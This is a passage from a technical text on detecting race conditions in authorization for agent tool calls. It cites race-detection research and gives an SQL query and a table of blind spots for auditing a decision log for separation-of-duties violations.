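
Some tools can find possible races without waiting for one to happen. Warszawski and Bailis built 2AD, which analyses the database queries of applications written in different programming languages. Their paper, *ACIDRain*, reports 22 new vulnerabilities found with it in software behind as many as two million online shops. Attackers could overspend gift cards or take goods without paying. Only five of the vulnerabilities came from a weak default isolation level, so switching to Serializable would not have been enough in most cases. It also wouldn't help Dana's company if the authorizer read the history in one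 transaction and stored the permit in another.

A possible race may be harmless, for example because a uniqueness constraint blocks the second write, so *Raccoon* (2020) verifies the races it detects. In *RACEDB*, Chen, Kwon and Lee argue that automated tools often fall short because races depend on how application logic and the database interact, and they take the application into account when detecting races.

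Such tools are good for finding unprotected checks in older software. But if the authorizer keeps its history in a separate service, the supplier register's query log may contain nothing that links Dana's two calls, and a tool that relies on that log would miss the conflict.

### Searching the decision log for past violations

A company that has already run an unprotected authorizer will want to know whether anyone has broken the rule. Suppose that a view called `permits` combines the decision log and the history described earlier, with one row for each permitted call:

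```
SELECT c.principal, c.supplier, c.cycle,
       c.request_id AS change_request,  c.state AS change_state,
       p.request_id AS payment_request, p.state AS payment_state
FROM permits c
JOIN permits p
  ON  p.principal = c.principal
  AND p.supplier  = c.supplier
  AND p.cycle     = c.cycle
WHERE c.duty = 'change' AND p.duty = 'pay';
```

The query compares the person, supplier and cycle directly instead of using the stored conflict key. If that key wrongly included the agent's identity, searching by it would miss the violations it had caused.

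Each row in the result is a case to investigate. If the bank rejected a payment and the system then correctly permitted a change, the query still returns the pair, with the payment marked as released. It keeps such pairs because a timer may have released a payment that the bank later made. The bank's statement shows whether the bank made the payment.

An empty result doesn't prove that nobody broke the rule:

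| Problem | Effect on the query | What else to check |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A call bypassed the authorizer | The log has no row for it | The supplier register's change history and the bank statement |
| Dana has two accounts | The two duties appear under different people | The staff directory |
| All agents use one service account | Different people's actions look like violations | Login records that identify the person |
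| V appears twice in the register | The two duties appear under different suppliers | Bank account and tax numbers |

*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits for a system that checks agents' calls before they run. The system's guarantee excludes calls that bypass the controller, and it takes the user's identity from the authenticated session, never from the model's text. If a log recorded whatever name the model supplied, a better query can't repair it. The company would first have to match each request to a login session, and it can't establish who acted where no session record survives.
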